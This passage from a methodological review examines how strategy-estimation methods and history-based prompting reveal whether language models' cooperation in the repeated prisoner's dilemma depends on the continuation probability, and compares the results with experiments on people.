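Standard errors are least reliable for shares near zero. Dvorak warns that the package's default method can make them too small and recommends a block bootstrap. This method draws whole participants at random with replacement, re-estimates the shares, and repeats the process many times to measure how much the estimates vary. For a language model, the natural block is a run, because the rounds within a run depend on each other. If several runs share a prompt wording or a human partner, that larger group should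 be the block. Otherwise, if a nearly deterministic model gives the same answer 50 times, its strategy will seem precisely estimated even if another wording would change it.

When there are many cells, the analyst can let the shares depend on covariates. Dvorak credits this extension to his 2018 work with Sebastian Fehrler, which used individual characteristics to explain people's choice of strategy. Analysts commonly set each share proportional to exp(aₖ + bₖx), where x is the covariate. If x is δ, a positive b for Tit-for-Tat means that its share rises, relative to a baseline strategy, as the match becomes more likely to continue. But this formula makes the shares change smoothly with x, while a self-interested player should switch abruptly at a threshold, so estimating separate shares for each cell is the safer starting point.

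### Short matches

At δ = 0.25, three in four matches last a single round. Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Always Cooperate all cooperate in round 1, so they look identical in those matches. Without errors, Always Cooperate can first differ from the other two in round 2, if the partner defects in round 1. Tit-for-Tat can first differ from Grim in round 3, if the partner defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2.

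| δ | Matches that reach round 2 | Matches that reach round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 1% |

In one-round matches, the likelihood depends only on the combined share of the three strategies, so any split among them fits equally well. The split the software reports can depend on where its search began. An apparent move from Tit-for-Tat to Grim when δ falls may therefore have no behavioural cause. The experimenter can avoid this error by reporting the combined share in the short cells.

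Even the combined share is uncertain if the error rate is unknown. If a model cooperates in 20% of one-round matches, a fifth of the runs may follow a cooperative strategy without error, or every run may follow Always Defect with an error rate of 0.20. Only later rounds can distinguish these explanations. The low-δ cells also contain few observations that could reveal a norm against defecting on a cooperator, because that norm does not apply to the opening move. More matches would help, and they cost less to run with language models than with people, but 1,000 matches at δ = 0.10 would still include only about ten that reached round 3.

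### Matches without a defection

Long matches do not help distinguish strategies that open with cooperation if neither player ever defects, which is likely when a cooperative model plays a copy of itself. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, only rounds that followed a defection in the same match could help distinguish these strategies. Such rounds made up 46.5% of all rounds when people could not chat with GPT-5.2, but only about 16% when they could.

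An accidental defection can reveal players' strategies by provoking a response, so players who make fewer errors reveal less. The estimated error rates in that experiment were 9% to 17% for people and 2% to 3% for GPT-5.2. Dvorak points out that the shares of Grim and Always Cooperate cannot be recovered from a mixture of the two if neither makes errors. He recommends simulating data from the candidate strategies before an experiment and checking that the estimation recovers the shares used in the simulation. For a test of motive, the simulation should use the match lengths and partners of each cell, since a design that passes this check at δ = 0.90 may fail at δ = 0.10.

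Tit-for-Tat and Grim can be told apart only if the partner returns to cooperation after defecting, because both strategies keep defecting against a partner who never stops. When people did not chat with GPT-5.2, the model usually answered a defection with a long punishment, lasting 2.4 rounds on average and often until the match ended. This behavior fits Grim, but it also fits Tit-for-Tat if the partner kept defecting.

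### Matches with a known last round

If the experimenter announces the number of rounds, the candidate strategies must include cooperate-until strategies. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round matches with an announced end, GPT-5 defected only in the last round. None of the four standard strategies produces this pattern against a partner who has always cooperated.

Suppose a model cooperates through round 9 and defects in round 10 in all 50 of its runs, and the candidates include only the standard strategies. Nine rounds of each run fit Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Always Cooperate, and one doesn't, so the three would have a combined share of 1 and an error rate of 0.10. Cooperation to the end with occasional mistakes would give almost the same result, so an experimenter might report that announcing the last round had no effect on the strategy shares. If the candidates included a strategy that cooperates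 through round 9 and then defects, it would take the whole share and the estimated error rate would fall to zero.

A ten-round match needs nine such candidates, one for each possible last round of cooperation from 1 to 9. Estimating all the shares then takes many runs. If the partner defects early, the candidates with later stopping points look alike because they have all begun to punish. When runs are few, grouping the candidates into early and late stopping points gives more stable estimates. Plotting the errors by round also helps, since random mistakes should not cluster at the end of the match.

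### Making the strategies show

An experimenter can make a match more informative by scripting the partner's defections. In one useful script, the partner plays Tit-for-Tat but defects in round 2 whatever the model has done. Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim then differ in rounds 3 and 4, as in the five-round example. The partner in that example would also separate the strategies, but it never reacts to the model's moves, so a self-interested model that realised this would always defect, even at δ = 0.90.

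Another option is execution noise, in which the game sometimes replaces a player's move with the opposite one. If each player's move has a 5% chance of being reversed in each round, about 64% of ten-round matches between two cooperators would include at least one unintended defection. At δ = 0.25, though, only about 2% of matches would have a reversal in round 1 and then continue to a second round. The noise also alters the game, so the experimenter has to tell the model about it and recalculate the thresholds. *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Heller and Tubul, 2023) cites an experiment in which people used more complex and lenient strategies when they could not observe each other's moves perfectly, but it leaves such experiments out of its own analysis.

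When matches are short, the experimenter can instead have the model play a block of, say, five rounds and reveal only afterwards in which round the match ended. Points from rounds after that do not count. Every match then yields five observations. The thresholds stay the same because a choice matters only if the match is still going, and in that case the chance of another round is still δ. But later rounds in the block are unlikely to count when δ is low. At δ = 0.10, the third round has a 1% chance of counting, so a model may treat it as practice.

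If the experimenter instead guarantees the first three rounds and pays for all of them, the stakes stay normal but the reasoning gets harder. At δ = 0.10, self-interested players would defect from round 3 onwards and so, by backward induction, in the first two rounds too. A model that cooperated in the first two rounds might be following a norm or might have failed to reason backwards.

### Asking for a choice after every history

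Language models allow a more direct approach, because an experimenter can describe any history to them without playing it out. Pal and colleagues described five situations: the first round, and a later round after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They called each model 50 times per situation, or 250 times in each version of the game.

Their prompt described an interaction with "another agent" and used the letters L and R in place of cooperation and defection. It listed the payoffs, what each player had chosen in the previous round and how many points each had received. The model had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. The fraction of cooperative replies in each situation gives five probabilities, which together form a memory-one strategy, meaning one that depends only on the previous round. The standard strategies have these probabilities of cooperation:

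| | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Defect** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Grim** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Win-Stay Lose-Shift** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This solves the problem of short and uneventful matches, because each situation receives 50 answers whether δ is 0.9 or 0.1. It also requires no list of candidate strategies. To compare two cells, the experimenter compares five pairs of percentages. For a norm against defecting on a cooperator, the critical figures are the cooperation rates after both players cooperated and after only the model defected, since the partner cooperated in both cases. If all 50 answers are cooperative, the true rate of defection under that prompt is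 unlikely to exceed 6%.

The method measures only how a model responds to the history described in the prompt, so it can miss the effect of earlier rounds. When the prompt described one previous round, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Pal and colleagues also tested a version that described the last two rounds, which takes 21 situations. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

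Some of the histories also include moves the model would never make in actual play. A prompt might tell a model that it has just defected on a cooperator, for example, and its answer then shows how it continues from someone else's choice. When the same models played ten-round matches against each other without a known end, they cooperated throughout, which agrees with their elicited strategies. But because no one defected, those matches tested only the opening move and the response to mutual cooperation, not the responses to defection.

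Experiments with people give a reason to check whether a model responds to a single described round as it would in a full match. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023), students first chose their moves round by round and later wrote rules that played for them. Cooperation after being exploited fell from 35% in the early matches to 12% in the last ones. Romero and Rosokha suggest that stronger incentives, deliberation and learning all contributed. A language model does not learn across separate calls, but having a full match in its context could still change its responses.

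### Pure strategies or randomising ones

Pal and colleagues found that GPT-5 cooperated in 27 of 50 calls when told that it had just exploited its partner. The model may follow one of two strategies for a whole match, or it may choose at random each time. Separate calls cannot distinguish these possibilities, but matches in which the situation came up twice could. A fixed strategy would give the same move both times, while independent random choices would give different moves about half the time.

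SFEM usually assumes that players follow fixed strategies with errors, and economists disagree about whether that is right even for people. In 2015 Yves Breitmoser proposed that most people play a randomising strategy called Semi-Grim. A Semi-Grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and cooperates with the same intermediate probability after either player has defected alone. The estimated shares can depend on which candidate strategies are included. According to Romero and Rosokha, one analysis of a treatment from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment found that 55% of the students played Tit-for-Tat, while another analysis of the same treatment found that 90% played Semi-Grim.

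Romero and Rosokha tried to settle the matter by having people state their strategies. They asked 124 students, playing at δ = 0.95, to set a percentage chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four outcomes of a round. Of these strategies, 67% involved some randomisation and 31% were pure. Nearly all the pure ones were Tit-for-Tat, Grim or Always Defect. Nobody entered Semi-Grim, but many of the randomising strategies resembled Tit-for-Tat, with players more likely to cooperate after they alone had defected than after only their partner had.

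Romero and Rosokha then ran the estimation on the moves these strategies produced. With Breitmoser's candidates, Semi-Grim was estimated to be the most common strategy, at 35%, but that share included some strategies close to Grim, Tit-for-Tat and even Always Defect. Romero and Rosokha explain that Semi-Grim can fit such different strategies because it ignores the first round, predicts correctly after the two most common outcomes, and has an adjustable probability for the rare ones. With 20 pure candidates, the estimation correctly identified the three main strategies but assigned Tit-for-Tat some of the share that belonged to randomising versions of it.

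The interface may have encouraged randomisation, since 99 of the 101 positions on the slider produced a random choice. In follow-up treatments that made pure choices easier and allowed longer memory, just over half of the students still randomised, but the amount of randomness in their play fell by about half.

Heller and Tubul grouped people by how they played, without a predefined list of strategies. They described each of 1,734 people from earlier experiments by five cooperation rates, one for the first round and one after each possible outcome of the previous round, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into five groups. About 30% of people nearly always defected, 25% played something like Tit-for-Tat, 20% a version of Tit-for-Tat that opens with defection, 20% something like Grim, and 5% nearly always cooperated. All five groups departed from the pure strategies in regular ways. For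 instance, people in the Grim group occasionally cooperated after their partner had defected. These results support several distinct types over one common randomising strategy, but they also show that treating every departure as a random error loses information.

If a model randomises its play, estimated strategy shares can differ between cells even when its behaviour does not. Suppose that a model plays Semi-Grim in every cell, opens with cooperation, and cooperates 35% of the time after a one-sided defection. Its partner defects only in round 2. The model's moves will match Grim perfectly if it defects in every round from round 3 on, which happens in 42% of four-round matches, 27% of five-round matches and 3% of ten-round matches. An experimenter who raised δ would get longer matches and see Grim's estimated share fall and the share of more forgiving strategies rise, although the model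 still responded to each outcome in the same way.

One way to guard against this is to compare the cooperation rates after each outcome as well as the estimated shares, since in this example those rates would be the same in every cell. Another is to test the strategies from both cells on the same histories. Romero and Rosokha did this by running every student's rules on one common set of 500 sequences of moves. The share of Always Defect still rose from 0.11 at δ = 0.95 to 0.35 at δ = 0.75, so differences in match length cannot explain the change.

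The assumption of fixed strategies is also harder to defend for some language-model experiments than for people. If an experimenter calls a model afresh in each round and shows it only the past moves, nothing else carries over between rounds. Two runs with the same history then have the same chance of cooperating next, so there are no hidden types of run for SFEM to identify, and the estimated shares only summarise the histories that occurred. SFEM is better suited to a model that can see its own earlier reasoning, because such a model can settle on a strategy early in a match and stick to it.

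### SFEM with language models

In an early application, Fontana and colleagues compared the play of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 with eight candidate strategies. Their averaged scores measure similarity to each strategy and are not shares, because they need not add up to 1. Llama 3 most resembled Grim however likely its partner was to cooperate. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled Grim against less cooperative partners and Always Cooperate when the partner's probability of cooperating exceeded about 0.6.

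The partners defected at random, so most matches included many defections. But Grim and Always Defect were hard to tell apart. Against a partner who cooperates 40% of the time, Grim cooperates for an average of 1.7 rounds before switching to defection for the rest of the match, so the two strategies differ in only one or two rounds out of 100. Fontana and colleagues also kept the payoffs and match length fixed, so their scores show how the models responded to different partners but not to different incentives.

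Anwar and Georgalos mention an earlier version of a paper by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner (2023) in which both δ and the reward for cooperation varied. Two GPT-3.5 agents played each other and mostly followed cooperative strategies such as Always Cooperate and Tit-for-Tat, and they responded little to either change. Because both agents cooperated at high rates, the doubts described above apply to the split between those two strategies.

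The experiment by Anwar and Georgalos is much more recent, with sessions between March and June 2026. Each of the 234 participants played seven matches, either against GPT-5.2 or against another person. GPT-5.2 started every match with no memory of earlier ones. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, which give an equilibrium threshold of 0.35 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.65. With δ fixed at 0.80, cooperation was consistent with self-interest throughout, so the experiment could not separate the motives and was not meant to. It does show how far estimated shares can move when only the partner's behaviour changes:

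| GPT-5.2's estimated strategy | No chat | Chat before the match | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| **Grim** | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| **Win-Stay Lose-Shift** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| **T2** | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| **Always Defect** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The share of Grim falls from 0.43 to zero between the two treatments with chat, a drop of more than four standard errors. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of matches in every treatment, and Anwar and Georgalos attribute the shifting shares to the different histories its human partners created, rather than to the model becoming far more forgiving when it could talk before every round. The estimate for matches without chat is the most informative of the three because it uses the most rounds after a defection. People defected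 first in 99.6% of the no-chat matches in which cooperation broke down, which gave GPT-5.2 many occasions to respond.

The chat messages provide a partial check on the estimates. When GPT-5.2 stated a strategy, 98% of the relevant statements described a reciprocal or trigger rule. That is consistent with the combined share of about 0.90 estimated for Tit-for-Tat and Grim in matches with chat beforehand, but it doesn't establish how that share divides between the two. The agreement was weaker for people. Grim had an estimated share of 0.56 in the same treatment but made up only 0.25 of the strategies they stated, and only about a fifth of their messages stated any rule.

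## Varying the chance that the game continues

An experimenter can test whether cooperation depends on future rewards by raising or lowering δ and changing nothing else. Economists have done this with people since the 1970s, and researchers have done it with language models in three studies from 2025 and 2026. In one of them, the stated chances of stopping were never high enough to rule out mutual cooperation between self-interested players.

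### Students with and without experience

The human benchmark is Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment with students. They ran 18 sessions of 12 to 20 students each, three for each of their six combinations of δ and R. Every match in a session used the same δ and payoffs. After each match, the computer paired the students again at random. Once 50 minutes had passed, the session ended when the match in progress did. Each student played between 23 and 77 matches and earned about $26 on average.

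The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round of a match:

| R | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | δ | First match | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **32** | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 34% | 10% |
| | | | 0.75 | 34% | 26% |
| **40** | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 54% | 19% |
| | | | 0.75 | 37% | 61% |
| **48** | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 57% | 39% |
| | | | 0.75 | 57% | 85% |

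In their first match, students did not cooperate more when δ was higher. Over all matches, they cooperated more at the higher δ for every value of R.

The treatments diverged as students gained experience. In the one treatment where δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, the share of students who opened with cooperation fell from 29% in matches that began during the first ten rounds of a session to 5.5% in those that began in rounds 111 to 120. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the share fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was both, the share rose from 47% to 71%, but three of those nine sessions ended with less cooperation than they started with, and only the treatment with δ = 0.75 and R = 48 reached high levels in every session.

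Dal Bó and Fréchette then estimated strategy shares from the later matches, those that began after 110 rounds of play:

| Strategy | δ = 0.50, R = 32 | δ = 0.50, R = 40 | δ = 0.50, R = 48 | δ = 0.75, R = 32 | δ = 0.75, R = 40 | δ = 0.75, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Defect** | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
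| **Grim** | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| **Win-Stay Lose-Shift** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **T2** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

At R = 32, raising δ from 0.50 to 0.75 crosses the equilibrium threshold, and the share of Always Defect falls from 0.92 to 0.65, a little under two standard errors. At R = 40, cooperation is an equilibrium at both values of δ, but the same increase crosses the risk-dominance threshold, and the share falls from 0.78 to 0.11, more than five standard errors. The students' strategies therefore changed more at the risk-dominance threshold, where cooperating stopped being a bad gamble, than at the equilibrium threshold. Experimenters shouldn't expect a language model to switch exactly at the equilibrium threshold, since experienced people didn't.

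The shares also put a rough limit on how many students followed a norm regardless of the incentives. In the treatment below the threshold, Tit-for-Tat had a share of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.085, which is compatible with anywhere from none to a quarter of the students following such a norm.

Even the low share may understate the norm, since a student who had met one defector after another could open with defection without breaking it. Depending on the treatment, students were 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. Cooperation below the threshold is easier to interpret in one respect when a language model starts each match with an empty context, because partners who defected in earlier matches can't have discouraged the model from cooperating.

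### What the pooled experiments add

Dal Bó and Fréchette's later survey pooled 15 papers covering 32 combinations of δ and payoffs, with 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. They estimated how opening cooperation depended on δ at different levels of experience and applied the results to the payoffs that Roth and Murnighan had used in 1978. For those payoffs, the equilibrium threshold is 0.33 and the risk-dominance threshold 0.50. The predicted rates of opening cooperation were:

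| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.50 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First match** | 48.6% | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| **Seventh match** | 29.8% | 49.3% | 68.9% |
| **Fifteenth match** | 19.6% | 50.3% | 80.8% |

The same increase in δ raises cooperation by about 14 points among beginners and 61 points among people playing their fifteenth match. These estimates come from a smooth curve, so we can't tell from them whether people switched abruptly at a threshold. Also, fewer than half of the participants played at least 15 matches.

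Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded from their 2011 experiment that cooperation may have to be an equilibrium to last as players gain experience, but that being an equilibrium is not enough. In the pooled data, too, cooperation was more common where an equilibrium could support it, and high only where it was also worth the risk for players who doubted their partners. This conclusion is about groups of people playing for money, and some individuals still cooperate when no equilibrium supports it. By the survey's estimates, one person in five opens with cooperation at δ = 0.105.

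It isn't obvious which row of the table to compare with a language model. A model has read a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, but like a student in the first match, it has no feedback from earlier matches. Beginners barely respond to δ. A simpler explanation than their following a norm and losing it within an hour is that they haven't yet worked out what the game rewards. The same may be true of a model whose cooperation stays flat as δ changes.

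### Dal Bó's random-ending design with six models

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* replicates a 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó in which δ was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Each session had 24 agents, four copies of each of six models, split into two groups so that no pair met twice. The researchers set the temperature to 1.0 and ran one session with δ rising and another with δ falling. In the prompt, they told each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, playing for money, and described the ending rule as the roll of a die.

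The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10, which give an equilibrium threshold of 0.54 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.67. Steady cooperation is therefore out of reach for self-interested players at δ = 0, just out of reach at 0.5 and a reasonable bet at 0.75. Turn-taking is already possible from a δ of about 0.38. These are the cooperation rates over all rounds:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
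|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 9.2% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| **Average of the six models** | 33.3% | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| o1 | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

People cooperated four times as often at δ = 0.75 as in a single round, while the models' average hardly changed. The comparison is slightly uneven because the human experiment used two payoff tables and the models played with only one. With the other table, the threshold is 0.45, so cooperation could be an equilibrium for some of the people playing at δ = 0.5.

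The models also behaved very differently from one another, although their average was flat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always cooperated, even though several models in its sessions nearly always defected. That rules out Tit-for-Tat and Grim. Strong concern for the partner does not fit the results either. A match with δ = 0 is the same game as one with an announced length of one round, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated only 37.5% of the time under the second description. A model that valued its partner's points would value them equally under both descriptions. People cooperated at nearly the same rate in the two versions, 9% and 10%.

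DeepSeek-R1 and o1, both trained to reason at length before answering, almost always defected. Self-interest requires defection at δ = 0 and is still compatible with it at δ = 0.75. Their results count against strong concern for the partner, but they don't show that either model would cooperate when cooperating would bring it a higher payoff.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated most at δ = 0.5, a pattern that none of the motives predicts. The samples are small (the percentages at δ = 0 are consistent with 32 choices per model), so a rise like GPT-4o's from 31% to 48% could easily be chance. The fall from δ = 0.5 to δ = 0.75 may come from measuring cooperation over all rounds. In a session with many defectors, a conditional cooperator cooperates at first and then retaliates, so longer matches lower its overall cooperation rate even if its strategy stays the same. First-round rates, or cooperation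 rates after each outcome, would avoid this problem.

### A sweep that stops at the threshold

Pal and colleagues asked their five models for a choice after each possible outcome of the previous round, so match length could not distort their results. They added one sentence to the prompt stating the chance that the interaction would end after each round, which was 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The chance of continuing, δ, was therefore 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 or 0.50. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

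Two models gave essentially the same answers in all four cells. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in 50 of 50 calls in every situation except one: after its partner had exploited it, it always defected. This strategy is known as Forgiver. Llama 3.3 played Grim, apart from two cooperative answers after mutual defection at δ = 0.90. The other three models changed in some situations:

| Cooperative answers out of 50 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.80 | δ = 0.50 |
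|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro**, first round | 49 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro**, after mutual cooperation | 50 | 50 | 49 | 44 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro**, after mutual defection | 24 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| **GPT-5**, after exploiting its partner | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| **GPT-5**, after mutual defection | 50 | 49 | 50 | 32 |
| **GPT-4o**, after mutual defection | 17 | 17 | 30 | 13 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o almost always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. None of the five models cooperated right after its partner had exploited it in any cell, which is evidence against strong altruism in all of them.

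The lowest δ in this sweep is 0.50, exactly the equilibrium threshold for these payoffs, so a self-interested player could cooperate in all four cells. A cautious one should defect at δ = 0.50, but cooperation is also an equilibrium there. A norm predicts steady cooperation from Claude or Llama across all four cells, but self-interest also allows it, so that result would not distinguish the two.

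Gemini's opening move is the clearest sign of sensitivity to the future. It cooperated less often with each fall in δ, and at 0.50 it did so in only a fifth of calls. But its cooperation began to fall at a higher δ than a calculating player's would. At δ = 0.80, opening with Grim is worthwhile if there is at least a 14% chance that the partner is playing it too, yet Gemini defected in 20 of 50 calls. Either it was very pessimistic about its partner in those calls, or it followed a loose association between shorter matches and defection. Once both players had cooperated, Gemini nearly always continued to cooperate, even at δ = 0.50. This fits a player following a rule, but also a self-interested one that has become more optimistic about its partner after seeing it cooperate.

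GPT-5 would seldom defect on a cooperator by itself, but when the prompt told it that it had just done so, it returned to cooperation in 43 of 50 calls at δ = 0.99 and in only 9 at δ = 0.50. A fixed rule against defecting on a cooperator requires cooperation at both values of δ, because the partner cooperated in the previous round. A self-interested player has a reason to return to cooperation if many rounds remain, and much less reason if the match is likely to end. This is the best evidence in the sweep that a model's cooperation depends partly on future rewards, though it concerns only how GPT-5 responds after defecting, not why it cooperates in the first place.

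For GPT-4o and Llama, mentioning a stopping chance mattered more than its size. When the prompt referred only to "several rounds", Llama cooperated in 13 calls after being exploited and in 49 after exploiting its partner. With any stopping chance in the prompt, both figures fell to zero. GPT-4o never cooperated after mutual defection in the original version but cooperated in 13 to 30 calls in the new ones, with no steady trend. Pal and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues, in which GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt stated even a tiny stopping chance. A tiny stopping chance leaves δ close to 1, so neither GPT-4's defection nor Llama's constant answers are a response to the threshold.

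### When a strategy is not an equilibrium

Pal and colleagues also tested whether each model's strategy was a Nash equilibrium against a copy of itself. Llama's strategy passed in all four cells, and GPT-4o's passed in all but the δ = 0.50 cell. The strategies of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 failed in every cell. A failure means that some other strategy would earn more against the copy, which doesn't by itself show that the model cooperated against its own interest.

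Claude's strategy shows why. Suppose that its partner always defects. Claude cooperates in round 1 and the partner gets 5 points. Claude then defects for one round, so both get 1, and after that mutual defection Claude cooperates again. The partner goes on collecting 5, 1, 5, 1 and averages 3 points a round, exactly what steady cooperation pays, except that the larger payment comes first. If there is any chance that the match will end, the partner does better by defecting:

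| Partner's expected points against Claude's strategy | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperating | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| Always defecting | 31.1 | 7.3 |

Claude's strategy thus punishes too briefly to deter a determined defector, but the game at δ = 0.90 still has many cooperative equilibria, including Grim. A self-interested player who expected its partner to reciprocate could make all the same choices as Claude.

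Passing the test does not prove self-interest either. Llama passed because Grim uses the harshest punishment available. It gave nearly identical answers at δ = 0.99 and δ = 0.50, so nothing suggests that it took future payoffs into account.

When δ is far enough below the threshold, self-interested players have no cooperative equilibrium, whatever punishment they use. If a model understands the game and still cooperates at such values of δ, its motives must include something besides its own points.

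### A cell where the future is worth little

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, included such a cell. They entered language models in evolutionary tournaments against ten programmed strategies, including Tit-for-Tat, Grim and random choice. Six of their seven tournaments began with 24 players, two copies of each strategy and each model. In each of five phases, every player met every other, making 276 matches. After each phase, the strategies with the best scores per move gained copies and the worst lost them.

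The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of stopping after each round. At 75%, the chance of continuing (δ) is 0.25. A self-interested player who defects then gains 2 points and loses about 0.7 points on average because the partner stops cooperating, so steady cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. Turn-taking can be one, but only just, because its threshold is exactly 0.25.

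Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played at all three stopping chances. The prompt stated the payoffs, the stopping chance and the history of the match, told the model to maximise its total score, and asked for its reasoning before its move. The models cooperated at these rates:

| | Gemini, δ = 0.90 | Gemini, δ = 0.75 | Gemini, δ = 0.25 | GPT-4o mini, δ = 0.90 | GPT-4o mini, δ = 0.75 | GPT-4o mini, δ = 0.25 |
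|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All moves** | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |
| **After both cooperated** | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| **After only the partner defected** | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0% | 15.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% |
| **After only the model defected** | 20.2% | 12.8% | 0% | 33.3% | 55.9% | no cases |
| **After both defected** | 8.3% | 12.2% | 0% | 8.9% | 16.0% | no cases |

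Gemini went from almost always cooperating with a partner who had just cooperated to never doing so at δ = 0.25. It sometimes opened with cooperation at that δ, but it never cooperated in a later round, whatever had happened before. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed rule or strong guilt, since either would have kept it from exploiting a partner who had just cooperated. However, Gemini probably had few chances to exploit such a partner, because it so rarely opened with cooperation and most matches ended after one round. The drop in cooperative opening moves is based on far more data.

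Payne and Alloui-Cros's figures don't quite support their description of GPT-4o mini's play at δ = 0.25 as unconditional cooperation. The model retaliated in five of the six cases where its partner had just exploited it and the match continued. This is conditional cooperation, which counts against strong altruism, though six cases are very few. Payne and Alloui-Cros also infer that GPT-4o mini never defected first, because no round followed one of its defections. But it cooperated in 95.7% of its 194 decisions, which implies about eight defections. Besides the five retaliations, as many as three may have been unprovoked, with the match ending before anyone could respond.

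If GPT-4o mini understood the game, mild concern for its partner would not explain this result. According to the formulas for the different motives, an explanation at δ = 0.25 requires a guilt weight of at least 0.27, or a weight of at least 0.43 on the partner's points. Lu and colleagues estimated a guilt weight of 0.61 for GPT-4o, which would be more than enough, and they found the same pattern of matching cooperation and punishing defection. However, GPT-4o mini is a smaller model and may have different tendencies.

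The model's written reasoning suggests that it may have cooperated out of mistaken self-interest rather than a norm. In one case it wrote that the match had a 75% chance of ending but cooperated anyway, because this might build trust and lead to more cooperative rounds. At δ = 0.25, the future gains are too small to justify cooperating. A self-interested player who overestimated them would reason the same way.

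Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models label a random tenth of the explanations. Where the two labels agreed, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations at δ = 0.25 mentioned the length of the match, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. The GPT-4o mini sample is tiny, and a written explanation need not reflect what produced the move. Still, GPT-4o mini may often have chosen its moves without using δ, which was supposed to change its behaviour.

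Smaller changes in the table deserve little weight. GPT-4o mini's cooperation after being exploited rose from 15.5% to 18.5% as δ fell from 0.90 to 0.75, and Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that it became more forgiving. But in two other tournaments they ran at δ = 0.90 with a different mix of players, the rate was 23.4% and 47.3%, so the mix of players shifted it far more than δ did. They ran each tournament only once, so they have no direct measure of how much the rates would vary by chance.

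Gemini's collapse is too large for that objection to apply, but its partners also changed. At δ = 0.25, only copies of Gemini and of a Tit-for-Tat variant that opens with defection remained by the fourth phase, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared after the second. The two models' overall rates therefore come from different populations.

### What a flat line or a step says about motive

A model that cooperates equally often at every δ may be following a rule, or it may act as if guilt made exploitation unattractive. It may also have ignored δ, misjudged how much the future is worth, or been tested only in cells where cooperation was compatible with self-interest. Each flat result so far has a rival explanation of this kind. In the sweep of stopping chances, Claude Sonnet 4 was never tested below the threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, but its behaviour changed when the same single-round game was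 described differently. GPT-4o mini cooperated when δ was well below the threshold, but the reason it gave was based on future rewards. The earlier finding by Kasberger and colleagues that GPT-3.5 agents responded little to δ is open to the same doubts.

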